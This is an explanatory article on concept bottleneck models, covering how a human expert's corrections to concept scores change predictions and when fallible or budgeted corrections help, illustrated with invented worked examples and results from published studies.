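# Concept bottleneck models and human correction: does it improve predictions when experts make mistakes or are rarely asked?

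## How a concept bottleneck model works and how a person corrects it

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first estimates which of a list of human-readable concepts are present in an input, then predicts a label from those estimates alone. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts are attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and the label is the species. For a knee X-ray, the concepts are features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the label is the severity of arthritis. A user can read and edit the concept estimates, whereas an ordinary neural network predicts the label directly from the pixels, so a user who doubts its answer can only accept or reject it.

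Researchers built face and animal recognition systems this way around 2009, before the design had its current name, but networks that learned the label directly soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the design with modern networks and came close to the accuracy of ordinary ones. Much of the appeal was that a person could correct the model. If a radiologist sees that the model has scored a bone spur where the X-ray only shows an artefact, she can change that one value and have the model recompute the grade. The design is now also used outside image recognition. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, point out that a language model that answers fixed questions about an input forms a CBM when combined with a rule that maps the answers to a decision.

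### The detector and the label predictor

Let x be the input, y the label and c = (c₁, …, cₖ) the true values of k concepts, each 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The concept detector g maps the input to k scores, ĉ = g(x), where ĉᵢ estimates the probability that concept i is present. The label predictor f maps the scores to a label. The full model is therefore

ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x)).

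The bottleneck is the row of k numbers in the middle, because they are the only information f receives from the image. Some datasets use graded concepts, such as how narrow the joint space is, instead of yes-or-no ones, but the structure is the same.

Koh and colleagues get this structure from a standard network by resizing one layer to k units, one per concept, and adding a training penalty when a unit's value differs from the recorded value of its concept. Someone has to record those values for every training example, which makes annotation cost k times as much, as Skirzyński and colleagues note, and few suitable datasets exist. After training, the model makes predictions from the image alone.

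### What a correction does

An intervention, or correction, overwrites some of the scores. A person supplies values for a chosen set S of concepts, the detector's scores stay in place for all the others, and the label predictor runs again. In the notation of Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, the edited scores are c̃, where

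c̃ᵢ = cᵢ if i is in S, and c̃ᵢ = ĉᵢ otherwise,

and the new prediction is f(c̃). Neither g nor f changes, so the correction affects this one case and does nothing for the next photograph.

Suppose a model must choose between a crow and a grey-winged species. The photograph shows a crow in glaring sunlight, and the detector gives "black wing" a score of only 0.2. The label predictor multiplies this score by 4, the other concepts together contribute −2, and a positive total favours the crow. The total is 4 × 0.2 − 2 = −1.2, which a logistic function turns into a 23% probability of crow. A birdwatcher looks at the photograph and sets "black wing" to 1. The total becomes 4 × 1 − 2 = 2, and the probability of crow rises to 88%. If the bird had been the grey-winged species and the birdwatcher had misread a shadow, the same change would have made a correct prediction wrong, because nothing in the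 label predictor checks whether a correction is accurate.

Such an edit changes a value inside the model and is not evidence of cause and effect in the world. In Koh and colleagues' example, swelling in a knee may accompany arthritis without causing it, but entering the true value for swelling can still improve the predicted grade.

### How training affects the response to corrections

Researchers train the two parts in three main ways, which differ in what f learns from before anyone corrects the model. In independent training, f learns from the recorded concept values, while g learns separately to predict them. In sequential training, researchers train g first, and f then learns from g's outputs, including its errors. Joint training fits both at once by minimising the sum of the label error and the concept error, with the concept error weighted by λ.

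A perfect correction gives f the recorded value of a concept. An independently trained f learned from such values, whereas the sequentially and jointly trained versions learned from detector outputs, which are distributed differently. Koh and colleagues found the expected trade-off on bird photographs. Before any correction, joint training had the lowest error of the three methods, at 19.9%, against 24.0% for independent and 24.3% for sequential training. An ordinary network's error was 17.5%. Corrections helped the independent model most, and Shin and colleagues later found the same in their own bird experiments.

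The form of the scores also matters. A soft CBM passes probabilities to f, while a hard CBM first rounds them to 0 or 1, usually at a threshold of 0.5. Rounding discards information, and hard models tend to be less accurate before correction. Some models instead pass on logits, the unbounded raw scores that are converted into probabilities, so a person correcting a concept has no obvious number to enter for "present". For their sequential and joint bird models, Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 95th percentile of its training values for a present concept and to the 5th percentile for an absent one. They suspected that this workaround partly explained the weaker response to correction. A joint model that used probabilities responded better, though its error before correction rose to 22.4%.

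### Leakage and incomplete concept sets

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines leakage as a CBM's concept layer passing on information about the label that the concept labels do not contain. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this leakage as I(y; ĉ | c), the information that soft scores add about the label for someone who already knows the hard concept values. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained a detector for two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. Both concepts were absent from every image, so their true values could predict the answer no better than chance. The scores gave 69% accuracy, because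 how much a digit resembles a four depends on which digit it is. A correction replaces such a score with a 0 or 1 and erases the extra information, so even a correct answer can make the prediction worse.

A concept set is incomplete when someone who knows the true value of every concept is still uncertain about the label. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, write this as H(Y | C) > 0. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the example of an animal classifier that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales". A person cannot supply a missing concept by correcting the others, so an incomplete set limits what correction can achieve. It also encourages leakage. In a toy task by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label depended on three independent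 concepts. A jointly trained CBM with only two of them ranked cases almost perfectly (0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while a network that received the true values of those two reached 0.875. The CBM's scores for the two concepts also carried information about the third. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept sets are usually incomplete, that an accurate model then needs some leakage, and that with suitable training this need not make corrections less effective.

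### The datasets

Four datasets recur in research on correction. CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) contains bird photographs with attributes marked by crowdworkers. OAI, from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, pairs knee X-rays with radiologists' readings. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) contains chest X-rays with 14 observations each, which a rule-based program extracted from radiologists' reports. *SkinCon* (2023) adds dermatologists' clinical descriptors to photographs of skin disease. The last column below shows how many papers used each dataset, out of 123 that Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed.

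| Dataset | Images | Label to predict | Concepts recorded | Concepts used | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 11,788 | bird species (200) | 312 | 112 | 72 |
| OAI | 36,369 | severity of knee arthritis (4 grades) | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| CheXpert | 224,316 | no abnormal finding | 14 | 13 | 7 |
| SkinCon | 3,230 | benign or malignant | 48 | 22 | 15 |

Researchers usually drop rare concepts because they give a detector too few positive examples to learn from. This is why they use fewer concepts than CUB, OAI and SkinCon record. In CheXpert, the concept left out is the label being predicted. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) predict "No Finding" from the other 13 observations. The labelling program assigns "No Finding" when it has marked no disease as present or uncertain, so this label follows almost mechanically from the concepts. For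 that reason alone, perfect corrections should look good on CheXpert.

### The founding test

Koh and colleagues tested correction on OAI and CUB. They simulated the expert by looking up the concept values already recorded in the dataset, which they call an oracle, so no radiologist or birdwatcher took part.

For the knee X-rays, the researchers corrected concepts in the same order for every knee in the test set. They chose the order using a separate validation set, where they replaced each concept on its own and ranked the concepts by how much the predicted grade improved. On the test X-rays, replacing 2 of the 10 concepts cut the root mean square error, a measure of typical error, from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a grading scale from 0 to 3. The exception was a joint model whose training had put little weight on the concepts, and its error rose slightly with corrections.

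In the bird test, Koh and colleagues corrected concepts in randomly chosen groups. Many of the 112 concepts describe the same property (red wing, black wing, and so on), so a single question about wing colour filled in the whole group. The error started at roughly 20 to 24% and fell substantially, but only after several groups, since many random questions had no bearing on the bird in view. Shin and colleagues later found that random correction halved the error after 11 of the 28 groups, or after 43 of the 112 concepts when they corrected concepts one at a time. Correcting every concept reduced the error to zero on CUB but left an error of about 29% on SkinCon, which they suspected was partly due to the limited concept list.

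The zero error is largely due to how the bird labels were made. A single crowdworker, not a birding expert, supplied each label, and the labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows were labeled as having black wings, every crow got that label. A correction on CUB thus inserts a fact about the species, whatever the individual bird looks like, and a full set of these facts nearly identifies the species. A person looking at one photograph, perhaps of a young bird or a female with different plumage, would sometimes answer differently. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic. When Shin and colleagues skipped the majority vote, random corrections no longer reduced the error at all.

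The knee labels are closer to what an expert would say, since most of the concept values come from one radiologist's reading. Koh and colleagues took this as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might beat either alone, but said it would take more careful human studies to show this. Some of the values were filled in, however, because radiologists scored every concept except joint space narrowing only in patients who reached the standard X-ray threshold for osteoarthritis (grade 2 on the original scale of 0 to 4) in at least one knee at some visit. Everyone else received zeros for those concepts, and the oracle inserted those zeros as correct answers.

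### Three assumptions about the person

The original result assumes that the person knows when to step in. The simulation replaced each concept it reached with its recorded value, which corrected any detector error without anyone having to notice it. A radiologist has to spot the wrong concept or rely on a rule that points to it.

It also assumes that the person is, as Collins and colleagues put it, "always certain and correct". But a doctor may be unsure whether an X-ray shows a lesion, and someone labelling a photo of a bird may not be able to see its tail.

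The last assumption is that asking a person takes no time or money. Koh and colleagues counted corrections but didn't account for the time or money they take. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) assigns every question a positive cost. Shin and colleagues estimated from the annotation times recorded with CUB that a person needs about 0.7 seconds per concept, while the detector scores all 112 concepts in under 0.02 seconds. A specialist's time costs far more than a crowdworker's, and models can have hundreds of concepts. Verghese and colleagues conclude that in practice people will correct only a few concepts.

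The sections that follow relax all three assumptions, beginning with what a correction is worth when the person who makes it is sometimes wrong.

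## When a fallible correction helps: the arithmetic

Corrections that are always right never make concept values less accurate, but a person who is sometimes wrong repairs some values and spoils others. In an invented example, a detector judges "black wing" correctly on 90 of 100 photographs, and a birdwatcher who is right 80% of the time overwrites all 100 values. She repairs 8 of the detector's 10 errors but spoils 18 of its 90 correct values, so the number of errors rises from 10 to 20.

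### The break-even rule

A correction replaces the detector's answer with the expert's, so the error rate afterwards is the expert's. If the detector is wrong with probability d and the expert with probability e, accuracy changes by d − e. A correction therefore helps only where the detector is wrong more often than the expert.

The detector's score can show where that is, provided the score is calibrated. Calibration means that among all photographs scored 0.7 for "black wing", 70% do show a black wing. At a score of p, the likelier answer is then wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), the smaller of the two numbers. If the expert is equally reliable at every score, asking her pays when

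e < p < 1 − e.

Asking an expert who is wrong 20% of the time improves concept accuracy when the model's score is between 0.2 and 0.8. At a score of 0.5, her answer cuts the chance of error from 50% to 20%, but at 0.95 it raises that chance from 5% to 20%. Asking a perfect expert (e = 0) never lowers concept accuracy, whatever the score. Asking also takes time, and *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) adds a fixed penalty for asking, on top of the person's errors, when training a model to defer. A penalty equivalent to 5 points of accuracy would narrow the band to between 0.25 and 0.75.

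The same reasoning covers questions with more than two answers, such as wing colour. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the optimal rule for deferral, which is to hand a prediction to a person only when their chance of being right exceeds the model's confidence in its top answer. Both quantities refer to the individual case, so an expert's average accuracy only approximates the chance used in the rule.

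Neural networks tend to be overconfident, which distorts the comparison between the model's confidence and the expert's accuracy. If a detector gives scores of 0.9 on photographs where it is right only 70% of the time, the rule skips questions that an 80%-accurate expert should answer. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* therefore recalibrates the concept probabilities before using them to choose questions.

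Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared human and model answers on 3,957 items, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. Both gave whole judgements rather than predicting concepts. A committee of three people was right where the language model Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, and Sonnet was right where the committee was wrong on 15.5%. Replacing every Sonnet answer with the committee's would therefore lower accuracy by 2.8 points, from 65.3% to 62.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would reach 78.0%.

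A person who chooses when to overrule the model can do better than her average accuracy suggests. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive the condition under which overrides help in yes-or-no decisions. Assuming an answer stands whenever the person and the model agree on it, overrides raise accuracy above the model's only if the model is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. The birdwatcher doesn't meet this condition, since she is right in only 8 of the 26 cases where she disagrees with the detector.

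Campagner and his co-authors applied the condition to seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer (simulated in some of the studies) and then decided. In a study of knee scans, radiologists disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer 440 times, and they were right 202 times. Their final accuracy was 77%, below the AI's 80%. Endoscopists assessing bowel lesions were right in 954 of the 1,205 cases where they overrode the AI. Their final accuracy was 80%, above both their unaided 77% and the AI's 73%. In three of the seven studies, the final decisions were more accurate than both the unaided clinicians and the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the unaided clinicians, and most overrides were mistakes.

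### From concepts to the label

A second invented example extends the rule to the label. A model has three yes-or-no concepts, and the label is their majority value. All eight combinations of concept values are equally likely. The detector is right 90% of the time on each of two "strong" concepts and 60% of the time on a "weak" one. An expert is right 80% of the time on each concept, and all errors are independent.

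With no corrections, there are three situations to work out:

- **All three true values are alike (a quarter of cases).** The label survives one concept error but not two. The chance of no error is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.486. The chance of exactly one is 0.054 + 0.054 + 0.324 = 0.432. Together they give 91.8%.
- **The weak concept differs from the other two (a quarter of cases).** The label is right if the detector gets both strong concepts right (0.81). It is also right if exactly one of them is right (0.18) and the weak concept is wrong (0.4), because the weak concept's error then adds a vote to the correct side. The total is 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.4 = 88.2%.
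- **One strong concept differs from the other two (half of cases).** By the same steps, the chance is 0.9 × 0.6 + (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) × 0.1 = 58.2%.

Replacing the relevant accuracies with the expert's 80% gives the other columns.

| True values | Share of cases | No correction | Weak concept corrected | All three corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 1/4 | 91.8% | 95.4% | 89.6% |
| Weak concept differs | 1/4 | 88.2% | 84.6% | 70.4% |
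| One strong concept differs | 1/2 | 58.2% | 74.6% | 70.4% |
| **Label accuracy** | | **74.1%** | **82.3%** | **75.2%** |

Correcting only the weak concept in each case adds 8.2 points. Correcting the two strong concepts as well takes away 7.1 of those points, because the expert is less accurate than the detector on them. A perfect expert would have reached 90.5% by correcting the weak concept and 100% by correcting all three. An expert error rate of 20% halves the gain from correcting the weak concept and removes nearly all the gain from correcting all three.

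A majority vote absorbs a single error in some cases, but other labels are less forgiving. Skirzyński and colleagues built a test in which a model checks Sudoku boards against 27 conditions, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if all 27 hold. One wrong concept is then enough to reject a valid board. With independent errors at rate ε on m concepts, the chance of rejecting a valid board is

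1 − (1 − ε)^m.

For 27 concepts, this is 24% at a 1% error rate and 56% at 3%. The formula also applies to a person who checks every condition, so even a very careful checker would wrongly reject many boards if her answers replaced all of the detector's.

### Weighing the two answers instead of overwriting

Overwriting discards the detector's evidence at the moment the person answers. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, keep both sources and combine them by Bayes' rule. Their method needs a calibrated probability from the model and a record of how often the person gives each answer when each answer is true. For a yes-or-no concept with score p, and an expert who errs at rate e whether the concept is present or absent, the probability that the concept is present after she answers "present" is

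(1 − e)p / [(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)].

If the detector's score is 5% and an 80%-accurate expert answers "present", the formula gives a probability of 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%, that the concept is present. Among 1,000 photographs with this score, 50 show a black wing and 950 do not. The expert answers "present" for 40 of the 50 and, mistakenly, for 190 of the 950, so only 40 of her 230 "present" answers are right. Overwriting the score with her answer would set the concept to 1 in all 230 cases, including the 190 where the wing is not black.

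Kerrigan and his co-authors show that, when there are two possible answers, the expert should overturn the detector unless the detector's odds of being right are higher than hers. An expert who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, and the detector's odds are higher only when its score is below 0.2 or above 0.8. These scores are the limits of the break-even band. If the model rounds its concepts to 0 or 1, overwriting only inside the band gives the same values as weighing the two answers.

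The two methods give different results in a soft CBM, which passes probabilities to the label predictor. In the earlier crow example, overwriting the "black wing" score of 0.2 with 1 raised the probability of crow from 23% to 88%. If the birdwatcher is right 80% of the time, Bayes' rule raises the score only to 0.5. The label predictor's total is then 4 × 0.5 − 2 = 0, so the probability of crow rises from 23% to 50%.

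Collins and colleagues let the person enter a probability instead of a firm yes or no. This records her doubt, but her answer still replaces the detector's score. If an expert enters 80% because she is right 80% of the time, the concept is set to 80%, even when combining her answer with the detector's 5% should give 17%.

Kerrigan and his co-authors tested the Bayesian method on ordinary image classification, again without concepts. On small images of everyday objects and animals, the person's error rate was 4.62%, the model's 6.10% and the combination's 2.85%. On a harder set of distorted photographs, the figures were 9.99%, 11.1% and 6.62%. Ten labelled examples were enough to fit a combination that made fewer errors than either the person or the model alone.

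### When the person and the detector fail on the same cases

The Bayesian formula assumes that the person's answer is independent of the detector's score once the concept's true value is fixed. Glare, blur or an awkward angle can violate this assumption by making both the person and the detector more likely to be wrong.

Suppose half of a set of photographs are clear and half are murky. The expert is right on 95% of the clear ones and 65% of the murky ones, an average of 80%. The detector is right on 90% and 70%, and its confidence scores match those rates. A rule based on the expert's average would send her the murky photographs, because the detector's confidence on them, 0.7, falls inside the band.

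| Photographs the expert answers | Accuracy on clear | Accuracy on murky | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Murky only | 90% | 65% | 77.5% |
| Clear only | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

In these invented figures, the uncertainty trigger selects the wrong half. The break-even rule still holds, but applying it requires the expert's accuracy on murky photographs, which her average accuracy doesn't show. Skirzyński and his co-authors saw a related effect when a language model made the corrections. The language model was about as accurate overall as their simulated expert but helped far less, because its errors fell on the concept that the detector also got wrong.

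Shared evidence also makes a Bayesian combination overconfident. If the detector gives "black wing" a score of 0.7 and an 80%-accurate expert agrees, the formula returns 90%. But if she agrees only because she relied on exactly the same visual cues, the right figure is still 70%. Nalisnick and colleagues call this double-counting and prove that it can spoil the combination even when the model's own probabilities are ideal. In their experiments on distorted photographs, the best-calibrated model never produced the best combination. It did on skin lesions, where the simulated expert had separate information because she saw only the patient's age, sex and lesion site.

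Kerrigan and his co-authors judged the dependence between human and model errors to be fairly weak in their two image datasets. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) estimated the dependence directly from 145 people's 28,997 classifications of the distorted photographs. They put the correlation between a person's and a model's underlying confidence at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people. Shi and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.41, between the errors of people and language models. Neither study measured concepts, but both suggest that independence is a convenient approximation and that a person adds information that a second model would not.

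One remedy is to estimate the correlation and allow for it, as Steyvers and his co-authors do. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that with ideal weighting a second source never makes decisions worse on average, although overlapping information reduces what it adds. The weighting is harder to get right when nobody knows how good the second source is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who receives numerical predictions from an AI of unknown quality. She can guarantee herself an improvement only if

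γ < δ × s.

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sources' errors, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth, and s is the share of variance in her signal that is noise. The more the errors overlap, the better the AI must be, or the worse she must be, for the guarantee to hold. The same algebra applies with the roles reversed, when a well-tested detector receives answers from an expert whose accuracy nobody has measured.

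### When the expert sees only a few cases

If a person reviews a share q of cases and accuracy on those cases rises by g, overall accuracy rises by

q × g,

because the other cases stay as they were. Reviewing 5% of cases and gaining 10 points on them adds half a point overall. A striking improvement on the reviewed cases can therefore be nearly invisible in the total.

The size of g depends on which cases the person reviews. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) calculate the total gain from review by adding up the model's expected error minus the person's for each reviewed case. If every case takes the same effort, the best plan is to review the cases with the largest difference first. The table below applies this to an invented model that is right 90% of the time. The expert reviews 5% of cases and is equally accurate on every kind of case.

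| Cases reviewed | Model's accuracy on them | Overall gain, perfect expert | Overall gain, 80%-accurate expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 90% | +0.5 points | −0.5 points |
| Those where the model is unsure | 50% | +2.5 points | +1.5 points |
| Only the model's errors | 0% | +5 points | +4 points |

The expert's mistakes turn a small gain into a small loss when selection is random, but most of the benefit remains when selection is good. The middle row is also the most sensitive to errors that the expert and the model share. If the expert's accuracy falls to 60% on the cases that confuse the model, the gain in that row shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.5.

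Raghu and her co-authors tried this kind of selection on retinal photographs used to detect diabetic eye disease. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the algorithm alone about 4%. Dividing the cases between them lowered the error rate to roughly 3.5%, partly because the algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the images, so doctors could give more opinions on the rest. Dividing cases using separate predictions of the algorithm's error and the doctors' error worked better than using the algorithm's uncertainty alone.

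Shi and colleagues had less success across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when they picked the best selection rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the person or the model alone, whichever was better. This may be partly because the person has information the system lacks, such as a patient's history. Nalisnick and colleagues show that a selection rule must then rely on the person's accuracy averaged over that missing information, so it will sometimes fail to send her a case she would have got right.

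## Choosing which concepts to ask about under a budget

A bird identification model has 112 concepts, but a birdwatcher might have time to answer questions about only five of them. An intervention policy is the rule that picks the five. Researchers have tested these policies almost entirely with perfect corrections, so the results are best read as upper limits on how much good selection can improve accuracy. The same questions should improve accuracy less when the person answering sometimes makes mistakes.

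### Six scoring rules

Shin and colleagues compared six rules for choosing concepts. Each rule gives concept i a score sᵢ, and the simulated expert corrects the highest-scoring concepts first. In the formulas below, ĉᵢ is the detector's probability that concept i is present, and ŷ is the model's current label probabilities. ŷ₁ and ŷ₀ are the label probabilities the model would give if concept i were set to 1 or 0, respectively.

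The baseline is random selection, which draws each score from a uniform distribution. The simplest alternative is an uncertainty trigger,

sᵢ = 1 / |ĉᵢ − 0.5|,

which favours concepts that the detector scores near 0.5. It takes no account of whether the concept matters for the label. The contribution rule does the reverse:

sᵢ = Σⱼ |ĉᵢ × ∂fⱼ/∂ĉᵢ|.

Here fⱼ is the label predictor's output for label j, and the derivative measures how strongly that output responds to a small change in the concept. In a linear label predictor, the derivative is the concept's weight. A concept scores highly if the current prediction is sensitive to it, even when the detector predicts the concept's value with near certainty.

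Two further rules try out both possible answers before asking. The first measures the expected change in the label,

sᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) × KL(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ × KL(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The second measures the expected fall in label uncertainty,

sᵢ = H(ŷ) − [(1 − ĉᵢ) × H(ŷ₀) + ĉᵢ × H(ŷ₁)],

where H is entropy, which is zero when one label is certain and largest when all labels are equally likely. (The paper prints this formula with the opposite sign, but its description matches the version here.)

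The sixth rule, sᵢ = |ĉᵢ − cᵢ|, picks the concept for which the detector's prediction ĉᵢ is furthest from the true value cᵢ. Nobody could use this rule in practice, because it requires knowing cᵢ before asking for it. Comparing the other rules with it indicates how much they could improve.

The rules can select different concepts to ask about for the same photograph. The table adds two more invented concepts to the earlier crow example, in which the model predicted crow with 23% probability.

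| Concept | Detector's score | Weight | Uncertainty | Contribution | Expected change | Expected fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wing | 0.2 | 4 | 3.3 | 0.80 | **0.224** | **0.176** |
| Fan-shaped tail | 0.5 | 0.5 | **∞** | 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Stout beak | 0.95 | 3 | 2.2 | **2.85** | 0.012 | −0.007 |

The uncertainty trigger selects the tail, which hardly affects the label. The contribution rule selects the beak, which the detector has almost certainly got right. The last two rules select the wing, where the expert's answer is fairly likely to contradict the detector's and would then change the prediction.

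### How much selection saves

On CUB, the uncertainty trigger needed 12 corrections per photograph to halve the label error, while random selection needed 43. After 20 corrections, the uncertainty trigger had lowered the error by more than 16 points and random selection by less than 4. On SkinCon, the expected-change rule did best, but its lead over random selection was smaller. The unattainable rule did very well on every dataset, so the practical rules were missing many of the detector's errors.

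No practical rule was best in every setting, and Shin and colleagues generated artificial data to find out why. Asking about the concept expected to reduce label uncertainty most did worse than random selection when no two labels had similar concepts. It was the best practical rule when labels came in groups of ten with nearly identical concepts, because one well-chosen answer could separate a label from the rest of its group. On CUB, it also did worse than random selection when the label predictor had been trained on the detector's outputs instead of recorded concept values.

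The uncertainty trigger did worse relative to the other rules when the artificial inputs were extremely noisy. The researchers suspected that a very inaccurate detector's uncertainty is a poor guide to where its errors are. Halving the error also took 17 corrections on such data, compared with 2 at a moderate noise level.

### What a question costs

Shin and colleagues write the total cost of a prediction with n corrections as

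τ_g + m × τ_f + n × τᵢ,

where τ_g is the time to run the detector, τ_f the time to run the label predictor, and τᵢ the time a person takes to answer. The number m depends on the rule. It is 1 for random selection and the uncertainty trigger, 3 for the contribution rule, and 2k + 2 for the two rules that try out both answers on all k concepts. With CUB's 112 concepts, that means 226 runs of the label predictor. At 0.03 milliseconds each they take about 7 milliseconds, compared with roughly 700 for one human answer. The computation would matter only with a very large model or very cheap labour, which the researchers call a hypothetical case.

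At 0.7 seconds per answer, 12 corrections take about 8 seconds and 43 take about 30. But the researchers got the 0.7 seconds by dividing the time crowdworkers spent on a whole group of concepts, such as all the wing colours, by the number of concepts in the group. Asking only whether the wings are black could easily take as long as asking what colour they are, even though the second answer covers the whole group.

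Selection saves less when one question corrects a whole group. To halve the error, the uncertainty trigger needed 7 group questions and random selection 11, compared with 12 and 43 questions when concepts were corrected individually. The contribution rule no longer beat random selection, perhaps because averaging the scores within a group discards useful differences. For the same number of corrections, choosing concepts individually was generally more effective, since answers from different groups overlap less. But if checking a group takes only as long as checking a single concept, 7 group questions take less time than 12 individual ones.

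The researchers also tried a separate annotation time for each concept. The expected-change rule still beat random selection, but it tended to select the concepts that took longer to annotate first. Counting corrections therefore understates the annotation time the rule requires, and people may also find the slower concepts hard.

A budget can apply to each case or to a whole batch. An equal allowance per case suits a clinic that reads X-rays as they arrive. A shared budget lets the policy skip easy cases and ask more about hard ones. In the CUB experiments, it was at least as effective as a per-case budget for every rule, and usually more effective. It gained little under the contribution rule, whose linear weights are the same for every photograph. With a shared budget, a fallible expert also gets more questions about unclear photographs, on which she may be least reliable, and these experiments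 could not reveal that risk.

### Adding cost to the score: CooP

*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* combines several of these ideas in a policy called CooP, short for Cooperative Prediction. CooP works on top of a finished CBM and scores each concept as

sᵢ = α × uncertaintyᵢ + β × influenceᵢ − γ × costᵢ.

Uncertainty is the entropy of the detector's probability. Cost is a number that the user assigns to the question. Influence compares the probability of the currently predicted label with the average it would have after the two possible answers:

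influenceᵢ = |(1 − ĉᵢ) × p₀ + ĉᵢ × p₁ − p|,

where p is the current probability and p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities after each answer. Because the formula averages before taking the absolute value, a rise under one answer partly cancels a fall under the other. In the crow example, the answer "present" would raise the probability of crow by 65 points and "absent" would lower it by 11, yet the influence score is only 4 points.

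Before using the policy, the researchers recalibrated the detector by isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing function from raw scores to observed frequencies. They used the training images, on which a detector is usually more accurate than on new ones, so some overconfidence may remain. They then rescaled uncertainty, influence and cost to between 0 and 1, and chose the weights α, β and γ that gave the best results on a separate validation set. Less than a fifth of CUB's 1,198 validation photographs was enough, because there were only three weights to tune.

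For each new case, the policy then runs in a loop:

1. Score every concept that the person has not yet answered.
2. Ask about the concept with the highest score, if the remaining budget covers its cost.
3. Insert the answer, run the label predictor again, and return to step 1.

The loop stops as soon as the top-scoring question is too expensive, even if a cheaper one would still fit the budget.

The researchers compared CooP with random selection and with a fixed order, chosen on the validation set and used for every case. On CUB, CheXpert and OAI, CooP beat the fixed order, which beat random selection. The reported gain from five questions is 5–10% over competitive baselines in the paper's abstract and 20–25% over any fixed order in its results section. On CUB, selecting concepts by uncertainty alone or influence alone beat the fixed order, and combining the two did better still. A reinforcement-learning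 policy did not beat random selection on CheXpert but slightly outperformed CooP on OAI after the first few questions.

Another comparison method, Skyline, uses the correct label to pick the concept whose true value would most increase that label's probability. It performed much better than CooP on every dataset. Like the rule based on true concept error, it is an upper bound that no deployed policy can reach.

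In the cost experiments, the researchers assigned random costs to the CUB and OAI concepts. For CheXpert, they consulted medical experts and set costs of 1, 3 and 10 for findings that are very easy, moderately difficult and very difficult to annotate. Including these costs in the score improved performance for the same total cost. The cost term could also include a penalty for likely mistakes, since findings that are harder to annotate may also be easier to misread, but someone would first have to measure how often experts get each finding wrong. The CheXpert simulation avoids this issue by changing every finding that the dataset marks as uncertain to "absent", so the simulated radiologist gives a firm "no" even when the written report was inconclusive.

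### Training a model to receive corrections: IntCEM

An ordinary CBM is trained without corrections. *Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Collins and colleagues, 2023) argues that this limits how well it responds to them. The paper's model, IntCEM (intervention-aware concept embedding model), is trained jointly to make predictions, choose which concepts to ask about and use the answers.

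IntCEM represents each concept by two lists of numbers computed from the image, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and gives the label predictor a blend of them:

ĉᵢ × v⁺ + (1 − ĉᵢ) × v⁻.

A correction sets ĉᵢ to 1 or 0, so the label predictor receives one of the two lists instead of a mixture of both. That list still contains information from the image, whereas a correction in a standard CBM gives the label predictor only a 1 or 0 for that concept.

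Each training step simulates a short session with an expert. The procedure first corrects each group of concepts with a probability of 25%. It then draws a number T, at first no higher than 2 and later up to 6, and a small policy network chooses T more concepts, one after another. The model receives the recorded value of each. Training penalises wrong concept predictions, and it penalises wrong labels at the start and end of the session according to

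(L_start + 1.1^T × L_end) / (1 + 1.1^T),

where L is the label error. After six corrections, a mistake at the end counts about 1.8 times as much as one at the start. A final penalty applies whenever the policy network departs from Skyline's choice. Skyline is usable here because the correct labels are available during training, and the policy network learns to imitate it without seeing them.

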